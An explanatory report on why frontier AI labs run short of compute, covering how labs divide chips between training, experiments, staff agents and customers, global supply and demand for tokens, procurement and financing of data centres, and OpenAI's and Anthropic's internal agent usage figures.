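# Compute shortages inside frontier AI labs: internal demand, rationing and model schedules

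## What does an AI lab use computing power for, and what counts as a shortage?

Compute is the AI industry's term for computing power, measured in chips, chip-hours, arithmetic operations (FLOP) or the electric power the chips draw. The chips are accelerators, built for the arithmetic of neural networks; Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best known. A frontier lab is a company, or a unit of one, that trains models at or near the best current capability. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, about 1.2 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies.

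Even fleets of that size are too small to meet demand. Researchers, engineers and paying customers share the same chips, so the lab has to decide who goes without. Outsiders can't easily judge how much those decisions delay new models or slow AI research in general, because labs publish little about how they use their chips.

### Four uses of one fleet

A lab produces a model in a training run, which starts with pretraining, when the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. The final training run produces the model the lab releases. It needs a large block of chips on a fast network, because the chips all work on one calculation and exchange results constantly. It occupies that block for weeks or months, so the lab cannot run it on whatever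 chips happen to be free. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Epoch assumes, the middle of those ranges gives a cost of roughly $400 million.

Before committing a block like that, researchers test their ideas on smaller ones. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists the uses of this experiment compute as trial runs at various scales, the generation of synthetic training data, and whole models that are never released. Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, explained in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* that useful results go to the people who decide on the big training runs, to reduce uncertainty before they commit the compute. Experiments range from a few chips running for a few hours to near-rehearsals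 of a final run. That range makes experiments the easiest use of compute to cut back, since a manager can shrink or postpone one without anyone outside the lab noticing.

The other two uses are both inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Labs count that output in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Internal inference is use by the lab's own staff and their agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a code editor. Rollouts, the practice attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, are part of training, so it is clearer to count them with the run or experiment they belong to. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for audited disclosure of how labs use their chips, instead counts them as internal inference, along with evaluations and coding agents.

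Serving is inference for customers, and demand for it varies with the time of day. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher and a cofounder of Epoch AI, said in Scientific American's 2026 interview *What is the AI compute crunch* that use spikes while people are awake, whereas training is continuous. If ten times as many people use a model ten times as heavily, the lab needs close to a hundred times the compute to serve them. Staff use presumably follows the working day as well, apart from agents that engineers leave running overnight. So a lab with enough chips for its busiest hour has some to spare at night. Small experiments can use those chips, but a final training run can't rely on them because it needs its whole block around the clock.

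### Where the money goes

The fullest published breakdown of a lab's compute spending is still the one for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI based it on documents that OpenAI had shown to investors and that journalists later saw. These listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. It then combined training and research into $5 billion of R&D compute, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates the two. The documents dated from September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. The inference figure presumably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

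Epoch estimated the cost of each final training run behind OpenAI's released models and got a total of about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion. Denain and Wu did the same for two smaller, newly listed Chinese companies and found shares of 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough guess about one video model, and it falls to about 12% without that model's family. All three figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation performed, because chips used for experiments are idle more often, between runs or after a crash.

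The size of the final training run is therefore a poor guide to how much compute it took to develop a model. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for its development as a whole, including experiments.

Newer figures split R&D from serving but do not break R&D down any further.

| Lab and period | R&D compute | Inference for customers | Origin of the figures |
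|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion (74%) | $1.8 billion (26%) | Epoch AI, from investor documents |
| OpenAI, 2025 | roughly half | roughly half | Epoch AI, from reported figures |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than a third | Anthropic's share-listing filing |

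The last row is the most recent and the best supported. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) takes the figure from the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, and companies face legal penalties for misleading investors in such documents. But the split is Anthropic's own estimate, and a company about to list has some reason to classify shared chips as R&D, since investors tend to see research as investment, while serving costs directly reduce the margin on each sale. The 2025 row is less reliable. Epoch AI inferred it from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue, and calls its own Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative. The apparent fall in Anthropic's serving share, from 40% to under a third, may therefore be partly due to a change of accounting basis. Heim told Scientific American that something like 60%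 of compute went to R&D, which fits the 2025 row, but he was citing recent reports, quite possibly the ones behind that row.

None of these breakdowns lists internal inference separately. The closest figure is a one-week snapshot in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its R&D compute for 13–20 July, and safety work about 6%. "AI-driven" describes who leads the work, so the 12% is at best a rough proxy for what staff and agents consume. Anthropic was also making a policy argument when it published these figures. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that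 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called days earlier for the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown, and that the company argued compute would be among the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify.

### What it means to be short

Users are short of compute when they want more than they get at the price or quota they face. The definition has to include the price or quota because a buyer who offers enough can always outbid somebody else for chips, even in a month when the world's supply is fixed. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, but even a lab that spends this much can be short of compute by this definition.

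Rationing means sharing out compute by decision, quota or queue when people want more than is available at the current price. Usage limits are one example. Scientific American reports that in late March 2026, some heavy users of Claude were hitting their five-hour limits within 20 minutes. Anthropic could have raised prices until demand fell to what its chips could handle. Heim expects companies to use prices this way eventually, but thinks they currently prefer limits so that everybody gets some access.

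Labs commonly allocate chips internally by quota or queue instead of price, which makes complaints from staff difficult to interpret. A researcher who pays nothing for chips will ask for more as long as one more experiment has any value, so nearly every research team is "compute-constrained" nearly all of the time. Asking what the lab gave up by refusing a request is more informative.

The opportunity cost of using a chip is the value of the best alternative use, which can differ greatly from the chip's rental price. Estimates put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion and its inference compute spending at $2.7 billion, an average of about $1.67 in revenue per dollar of inference compute. At that average, moving a dollar's worth of compute from serving to research would lose the company $1.67 in revenue if paying customers were waiting, but almost nothing if the chips were idle overnight.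 The loss also depends on how customers pay. Extra requests bring in more money from a customer who pays per token, but not from a heavy user on a flat monthly fee, so limiting the flat-fee user loses the lab goodwill and perhaps next month's subscription. The value of research compute is even harder to estimate, because nobody knows beforehand what an experiment will be worth.

### A toy budget

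In this invented example, a lab has 100 units of compute and gives 20 to final training, 30 to experiments, 10 to its staff and 40 to customers. A year later it has 150 units, but its models have become popular and its engineers use AI agents all day.

| Use | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final training and experiments | 50 | 40 |
| Staff (internal inference) | 10 | 30 |
| Customers (serving) | 40 | 80 |
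| Whole fleet | 100 | 150 |

Although the fleet grew by half, the compute left for training and experiments shrank by a fifth. The lab would have needed 160 units to keep that share of compute at its earlier amount. If it keeps the final training run at 20 units, experiments drop from 30 to 20, a cut of one third. If the next model needs a run twice as large, no compute is left for experiments until that run ends.

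The same table also supports a more favorable description. If we count internal inference as part of R&D, as some authors do, R&D compute rose from 60 units to 70. Both descriptions are accurate, so any claim about a lab's R&D compute needs to define the term.

Real labs need not follow this path. Serving rose from about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled during 2025, and it cites a projected rise in the company's R&D compute spending from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. Research had more compute even though its share fell. In the toy budget, research loses compute only when the combined amount used by customers and staff grows by more than the lab's total does that year.

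### Late release, late training, slower research

People who say that a compute shortage "delayed" AI may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

A lab may release a finished model late because it lacks the chips to serve it to millions of people. Staff may already be using the model, and research inside the lab can continue. Adding serving capacity, raising the price or tightening usage limits would fix the problem.

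A shortage can also make a lab train a model late. This happens when no block of chips is both large enough and free for long enough, perhaps because a data centre opened behind schedule or another training run overran. In the meantime nobody inside or outside the lab has the model, and any later work that builds on it is delayed too.

Research as a whole can also go slower, with no missed date anywhere. Teams test fewer ideas each month, and the next model arrives on schedule but weaker than it would have been. This is the hardest of the three to observe, since the comparison is with experiments that nobody ran. One can at least put a rough size on it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reasons that researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work, and that compute without researchers has nothing worth running. To express this,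 Tadepalli borrows a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

"Software progress" here means better methods, not more chips. R&D compute in this formula means the compute used to run tests, so the toy lab's figure fell from 50 to 40. With labour unchanged, its rate of progress drops by about 10%, because 0.8^0.45 is roughly 0.90. A 20% rise in effective research labour would offset that loss, and the 20 extra units that staff and agents now use might well produce such a rise. One modeller chose the exponents, and different ones would change these results.

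The three effects can move in opposite directions. Suppose the toy lab delays its new model, so that customers use 60 units in the second year instead of 80. Training and experiments then get 60 units instead of 40. The model comes out late, but by the same formula research runs about 9% faster than the year before.

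## Why are the leading labs short of compute while so much is being built?

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI accelerators equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, roughly three times as many as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Yet a few months later, Anthropic's customers were running into usage limits. One reason is that demand for tokens was growing faster than the supply of chips. The leading labs also had less than half of the world's chips, and they get theirs largely through contracts signed a year or two ahead, when they can only guess how popular their models will be.

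### How many tokens the world's chips can produce

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares supply and demand in output tokens per second. It estimates supply by calculating how fast the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, could run Kimi K2.6 if they did nothing else. Kimi K2.6 is a publicly downloadable model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and it stands in for the labs' own models, whose designs are secret. At the end of 2025 there were about 3.4 million Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The calculation assumes they are all in racks of 72.

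Chips answer a request in two stages. During prefill they process the whole prompt at once and store the results in memory. During decoding they produce the answer one token at a time, and for each token they have to read the model's parameters and the stored results out of memory again. Prefill therefore depends mostly on how fast the chips do arithmetic, and decoding on how fast their memory supplies data. Software can overlap the two stages, so that the chips do arithmetic for one group of users while they wait on memory for another. Suppose B users share a rack, each with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. Whichever resource has more work to do sets the time for the whole batch, in milliseconds:

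time per batch ≈ max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B)

The first term is the time spent on arithmetic. The 869 in the second is the time the rack takes to read all the parameters a thousand times, once per output token, and it is the same for one user or five hundred. Output therefore rises from about 109,000 tokens a second with 100 users to about 667,000 with 869. Beyond 869 users, arithmetic is the limit, and adding more only makes everyone wait longer. Longer prompts lower that threshold, to about 130 users for a prompt of 25,000 tokens.

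Real racks are slower than this. Epoch AI checked a fuller version of the formula against 111 benchmark runs of Kimi's previous version, which the analysis firm SemiAnalysis had published. The best fit had the chips reaching about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. That correction lowered the estimate for one rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. For all the Blackwell chips together, the results were:

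| Prompt and answer, in tokens | Kind of use | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | general | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | typical coding agent | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | long coding session | 500 million |

The fortyfold range comes entirely from prompt length. A coding agent's prompts are long because they include its files and earlier steps. If customers switch from chat to agents, they can use up a fleet's capacity even if there are no more customers than before and they get no more tokens back.

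### Tenfold growth in tokens

There is much less evidence on demand. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the research newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both figures had been growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimated that the Blackwell chips could have handled all of that traffic if prompts were short or medium in length, so the study doesn't show that the world had already run out of chips.

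To see where demand might be heading, the researchers extrapolated from reports of heavy token use at Meta and Apple to the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily. At that rate, they would want between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With the longest prompts, the chips could produce only 500 million a second.

Supply grows about 3.4 times a year in this model. If token use keeps growing tenfold a year, the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples annually, but the date of the shortage depends heavily on where demand starts. With medium prompts, the chips can produce 6 billion tokens a second. Demand would overtake that supply in under five months if it started at 4 billion tokens a second, but would take more than three years if it started at 200 million. Epoch AI concluded that a crunch was probably near if the trends held, particularly for long agentic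 work. These figures are consistent with that conclusion, but also with a fairly long wait.

The tenfold figure is the weakest part of the comparison. It counts a token from a small, cheap model the same as one from a flagship, so demand for compute may be growing much more slowly than the number of tokens. Cheaper inference makes demand even harder to estimate, because it lets one chip serve more people but also makes new uses worth paying for. On the supply side, the calculation understates the compute available for inference by leaving out 60% of the world's AI computing power. It also overstates it by assuming that the Blackwell chips only run inference, when labs use half or more of their compute for R&D.

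Rental prices are probably better evidence of a shortage than token counts. Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, even though AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year.

### Newer figures for supply

In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6 times in 2023. Growth may have slowed further within that period, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. A temporary lull between chip generations would also look like a slowdown, and Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin, when its latest quarter ended in July.

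These figures cover new chips, but the labs use the accumulated stock, which has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production* data. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth must also fall towards 2.5 times, because recent sales make up more and more of the total. It may already have slowed that far, since the most recent estimate of one-year growth in compute capacity, in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, is 2.6 times.

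Capacity for running agents grew faster, by a factor of 4.6, the figure in Li's title. The index behind that figure, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, covers memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Supply for agents has therefore been growing faster than the May study assumed, but it still falls behind a tenfold rise in tokens by a factor of about 2.2 a year, instead of 2.9.

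Supply can also rise quickly. In one quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That quarter's shipments had more computing power than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

### Most of the chips are in other hands

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The range mostly reflects uncertainty about how long chips take to go into service after they are sold. If the delay is one quarter, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running worldwide. If it is two quarters, the total was about 12 million. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100 equivalents are 11% of the larger total and 14% of the smaller.

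The same analysis estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably have under half of the world total. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (the maker of the Grok models, now part of SpaceX) and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta. Later median estimates from Epoch AI for the five add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the world total if that total is 16 million, but 51% if it is 12 million. Their combined share is therefore likely, but not certain, to be under half. The least certain part of the calculation is how much of Google's and Meta's fleets goes to their labs.

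Much of the remaining compute goes to work that has little to do with frontier models. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute and use a good deal of it to choose which posts, videos and ads people see. Google also rents chips to cloud customers. Some of the rest goes to smaller developers, companies that host open models, and companies that build models for images, biology and robotics.

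Epoch AI found that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A lab that rents compute depends on owners having chips available, and those owners may need the chips themselves or, like Google, compete with the lab.

Labs can still outbid other users for compute, and they have been doing so. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the rise in rental prices. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs that start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing at those rates have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. As long as other users still hold enough chips for the labs to bid for, a lab's shortage comes from the price of chips and the time it takes to get them.

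### From order to working chips

Nobody can order a gigawatt of compute and get it the following week, as Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, points out in the interview transcript *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, from Sozai. (OpenAI's whole fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.) Preparing the site usually takes longest, because it needs permits, a building and a large power connection before any chips can run. Rao therefore plans one to two years ahead, which is a long time for a company whose revenue can triple in a quarter.

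Installing the chips is comparatively quick. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it took only weeks.

Anthropic's own programme gives an idea of how long it takes to turn money into compute. The company announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the contracts that followed. Lenders have committed $34.5 billion for racks of TPUs and release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027, which would leave nearly a third of the money unspent more than eighteen months after the announcement because the remaining racks had not yet arrived.

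The leases last much longer than the wait for compute. Anthropic has leased the racks for five years. At Lake Mariner, one of the sites, the data centre company Fluidstack has leased the buildings for an initial ten years to supply Anthropic.

### How much to buy

Rao describes the planning problem as a "cone of uncertainty". When a business grows exponentially, a small change in its weekly or monthly growth rate makes a large difference a year or two later, so Anthropic models a range of scenarios and works backwards from them to decide how much compute to order. Suppose a lab expects demand to grow 10% a month and orders exactly enough compute for that. The table shows what happens if its forecast is wrong by two percentage points.

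| Actual monthly growth | Demand after 6 months | The order is | Demand after 18 months | The order is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.6× | 12% too large | 4.0× | 39% too large |
| 10% | 1.8× | right | 5.6× | right |
| 12% | 2.0× | 10% too small | 7.7× | 28% too small |

Anthropic's run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026). Growth in 2025 averaged about 20% a month. A planner who assumed that pace would continue would have expected about $32 billion by the end of July, half the reported figure, and Anthropic's own error could easily have been larger. Revenue isn't the same as demand for compute, because prices and efficiency also change, but it is hard to make up for an error that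 large with better software.

Anthropic's leaders argue that buying enough compute for the highest demand forecast is too risky. "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business," Rao says in the Sozai transcript, and Dario Amodei has also argued that overbuying could bankrupt the company. As finance chief, Rao has an obvious interest in presenting a shortage as the result of prudence, but the arithmetic supports his claim, at least when the overbuying is large.

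Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year today, expects to earn $56 billion a year in eighteen months, and commits half of that, $28 billion a year, to compute. If revenue grows 8% a month, it reaches $40 billion and compute takes 70% of it, which would be painful but survivable with help from investors. At 6% a month, revenue would still double every year, faster than at almost any other large business, but compute would take nearly all of it. The lab would have almost nothing left for salaries and could become insolvent.

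A lab that has bought too much compute can sublet it, and should find takers while other labs are short. Subletting would help little if demand fell across the whole industry, because every lab would be trying to do it at once. Rao's own hedges are contracts with some flexibility and software that lets Anthropic run any kind of work on Amazon's, Google's or Nvidia's chips. The software helps when the mix of work differs from the plan, but it doesn't add any chips.

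Anthropic also had less compute than OpenAI, its main rival, to absorb unexpected demand. An internal OpenAI memo cited by Epoch AI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, against OpenAI's 1.9. The memo comes from a competitor, but Epoch's own estimates give a similar ratio. Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled in three months, while OpenAI's took about a year to triple.

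### What late purchases cost

A lab that has ordered too little compute can rent an existing data centre. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025, and suspects that it includes a large premium.

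A rough calculation supports this. At $3 per H100-hour, the top of the range Epoch used for GPT-4.5's training run, $15 billion rents about 570,000 H100s for a year. To get that many at that price, Anthropic would need about 270,000 from Colossus 2, slightly more than the site seems to have held at the end of 2025. The site has been expanding since, so this remains possible.

The racks that Anthropic arranged in advance look far cheaper than Colossus. They cost $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt, or about $7 billion a year over the five-year lease, before interest, buildings and electricity. Judging by OpenAI's fleet, a gigawatt is very roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. Even if those extra costs doubled the bill, Anthropic would pay about as much as for Colossus and probably get considerably more compute, but the chips at Colossus were already running.

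Anthropic's compute spending rose from around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to a reported $6 billion in the second, and Epoch AI puts the third at nearly $10 billion. Fortune reported in November, citing the company's securities filing, that Anthropic had gone from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, on revenue of $17 billion, and that it mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. The explanation is plausible, since an average premium of 6% on the quarter's compute would account for the entire loss. It is also convenient for a company about to sell shares, because it suggests that the loss is temporary.

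Paying the premium may well have been sensible. At the 2025 average of about $1.67 in revenue per dollar of inference compute, a lab could pay two-thirds more for its chips and still cover their cost by serving customers who would otherwise go elsewhere. A lab that buys too little compute loses margin for a few quarters, which is much less serious than the insolvency it risks by buying too much. This helps explain why a careful lab would rather risk running short.

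### Money or powered sites

Difficulty borrowing does not seem to explain the shortage, at least at Anthropic. Epoch AI found nearly $50 billion of debt behind the company's programme, which Anthropic announced when it had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue. Investors put together much of the money in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

Under this arrangement, Anthropic doesn't have to raise the purchase price itself. A company that exists only for this deal borrows the $34.5 billion, buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments go towards interest and principal. Broadcom, which profits from every TPU, has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75% interest on the largest portion of the debt Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it doesn't. The buildings are financed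 in a similar way. Five projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, and Google backs part of Fluidstack's rent.

The gap between those two interest rates roughly measures how much lenders worry about Anthropic. It overstates the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the lenders without the guarantee are also repaid last. Even so, paying the higher rate on the $24 billion borrowed at the lower one would cost an extra $660 million a year, under 2% of what Anthropic now spends on compute. But lenders may not have supplied that much without a guarantee, since they lent only $4.5 billion on those terms.

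Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the tightest limit in the near term, and the rise in rental prices supports this. If labs couldn't raise money, owners would be struggling to rent out their chips and prices would be falling. Sites with a large power connection, permits and a builder ready to start are scarcer than financing. Anthropic and Fluidstack spread their programme over several developers so that they could build at all five sites at the same time.

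This is only one case, though, and the lab involved has the fastest-growing revenue in the industry. Most of the lending also depends on Broadcom's and Google's credit, which is large but limited, and no lender has yet been through a default. The big cloud companies' finances are under growing strain too. A June 2026 projection in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle overtaking their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

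Money could become the tighter limit later in the decade. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading labs use most of the world's chips, they can keep quadrupling their compute each year only if that spending more than doubles annually, even as chips improve. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $4 trillion in 2029, which Epoch considers feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically by then.

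## How much compute do a lab's own engineers and agents use?

A lab has to forecast its own demand for compute as well as its customers'. At OpenAI, the typical researcher's use of agents grew more than fortyfold between late March and mid-August 2026. The company's *Research acceleration*, published that September, describes this internal inference in unusual detail.

### OpenAI's figures

By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI valued the tokens at the API prices it charges outside developers. Across the research organization, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for fewer total hours than the humans worked.

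OpenAI updated the figures in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), median use had reached $2,400 a day in October, and agents averaged 5.7 workdays per researcher. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put top researchers' use at up to $23,000 a day. The annual amounts below assume 250 working days.

| Use per researcher | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
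|---|---|---|
| Median, per day | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Median, annual rate | about $150,000 | about $600,000 |
| Heavy user, per day | over $7,000 (90th percentile) | up to $23,000 |
| Heavy user, annual rate | about $1.75 million | up to $5.75 million |
| Agent runtime per day, on average | 24.8 hours | 45.6 hours |

Nobody had sustained the August rate of token use for anywhere near a year. The median in late March was $14 a day, according to Tunguz, a venture capitalist who writes about software. Emberson's Epoch AI analysis of the recent trend is titled *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. A researcher whose use doubled every month until it reached $600 a day would have used only about $18,000 worth of tokens by then. Annual estimates also depend on how many days are counted. Tunguz gives $2.5 million a year for the 90th percentile, apparently by multiplying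 the daily figure by 365.

### What the figures count

OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The figures cover most of this group's use of coding agents but miss some because the tools change so quickly.

They also leave out the rest of the company. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) compares departments by the output tokens of their median user. Between November 2025 and June 2026, this figure rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. The departments started from different levels, so these multiples don't show which one uses the most compute, but they suggest that research is only part of OpenAI's internal demand.

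The dollar amounts cover only inference. Agents can also launch experiments, which use compute that token counts don't include. OpenAI's active experimenters each ran more experiments in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI also had much more compute by then, so agents may explain only some of the increase. Still, a researcher who delegates work to agents probably needs more compute than the dollar amounts include.

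Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that the 24.8 hours of daily runtime add up all the agents a researcher has running, including the subagents that other agents start. A single agent running day and night would log nearly as much, and so would four agents running at once for about six hours. The second case is closer to how OpenAI's researchers work, since by October more than two thirds of them averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. Total runtime is a poor guide to how much useful work the agents did or how much compute they used. An agent that waits half an hour for a test to finish may log the time while using hardly any tokens.

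Between August and October, average runtime rose 1.8-fold while the median dollar amount rose fourfold. Part of the gap may arise because one figure is an average and the other is a median. But the agents probably also used more tokens per hour, or more expensive tokens. When staff switch to a model with a higher list price, their use in dollars rises even if they do the same work. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship released in early September, had no public price in mid-August, so OpenAI must have assigned a price to any use of it in the August figures.

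OpenAI also sorted the tokens by type of work. In January, most went to writing research and infrastructure code. That use kept growing, but by August researchers were also using many more tokens for technical help and for monitoring training runs. One team stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments because so few people came. High-level planning still accounted for very few tokens.

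### Why the median doesn't give a total

It is tempting to multiply $600 by the number of researchers to get OpenAI's total. But the total depends on the mean, and a few very heavy users can raise the mean a long way without moving the median at all. The two published figures are enough to set a minimum. Half of the researchers used at least $600, and a tenth of them used at least $7,000, so even if everyone in the lower half used nothing:

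mean ≥ 0.4 × $600 + 0.1 × $7,000 = $940 a day

The true mean must be higher, but we can't tell how much higher without knowing what the top tenth used. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers. The lower half average $200 a day, the next 40% average $2,500, and the top tenth average $15,000. This lab's median and 90th percentile would be about the same as OpenAI's, but its mean would be $2,600 a day, and its researchers would use $650 million of tokens a year. Multiplying the median by the headcount would give $150 million. The top tenth account for more than half of the total, so a limit that affects only the typical researcher would save little compute.

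### What a $600 day costs the lab

Fortune (2026) described the $600 as computing costs, which isn't quite right. As The Rundown AI noted, you can't tell from published API rates what OpenAI pays to run the same work. API prices normally include a margin above the cost of the chips, and a lab doesn't pay itself that margin.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of what $600 of tokens costs to produce. At its 2025 average of about $1.67 in revenue per dollar of inference compute, the cost would be $360. More recent figures suggest a lower cost. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure expense, which includes research as well as serving, according to the research firm Sacra. If customers still used less than a third of the compute, as they did in the first half of the year, each dollar spent on serving them brought in more than $5, and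 $600 of tokens would cost less than $120. OpenAI's margin may well differ, partly because it serves so many people for free.

When paying customers are waiting, the opportunity cost is much higher than either amount. The lab loses the full $600 in sales, and possibly more, because when a lab limits use instead of raising prices, some customers would pay more than the list price.

Researchers also seem to find other uses for spare chips quickly. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Those percentages imply that Astra's class had been using about a quarter of the chips in these workloads, and that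 total use fell by only around 2%. The replacement work was evidently worth running, though it was presumably less valuable, or researchers would have been doing it already.

Growth like this can't continue for long without affecting everything else the lab does. At the 2025 margin, the invented lab's $650 million of tokens would take about $390 million of compute, or around 4% of the $9 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on R&D compute in 2025. A fourfold rise, like the one in OpenAI's median between August and October, would bring that share to 17%. Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven work took 12% of its R&D compute for a week in July is of the same order. If use then kept doubling every month, it would reach the full $9 billion in another two and a half months, and a budget twice as large would last only one month longer. Unless growth slows or tokens become much cheaper to produce,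 someone will have to decide how much compute staff may use at the expense of customers and experiments.

### How Anthropic's internal use compares

Anthropic has described its internal use mostly by the work Claude does, not by tokens per person. In the September measurements that included the 12% estimate, it reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt while a human supervised. The index weights each task by how long a human would need to do it, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. A lab could reach 26% with tasks that use little compute or a great deal, so the figure can't be converted into a number of chips.

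Other evidence confirms that internal use is large but doesn't measure it. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described hundreds of agents, and on some days thousands, maintaining the company's code. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Cherny had Claude rewrite a desktop app over more than two weeks and estimated that the job started thousands of agents, perhaps tens of thousands. In the interview from Sozai, Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, names faster internal product work as one of three uses for the company's compute, alongside model development and serving customers.

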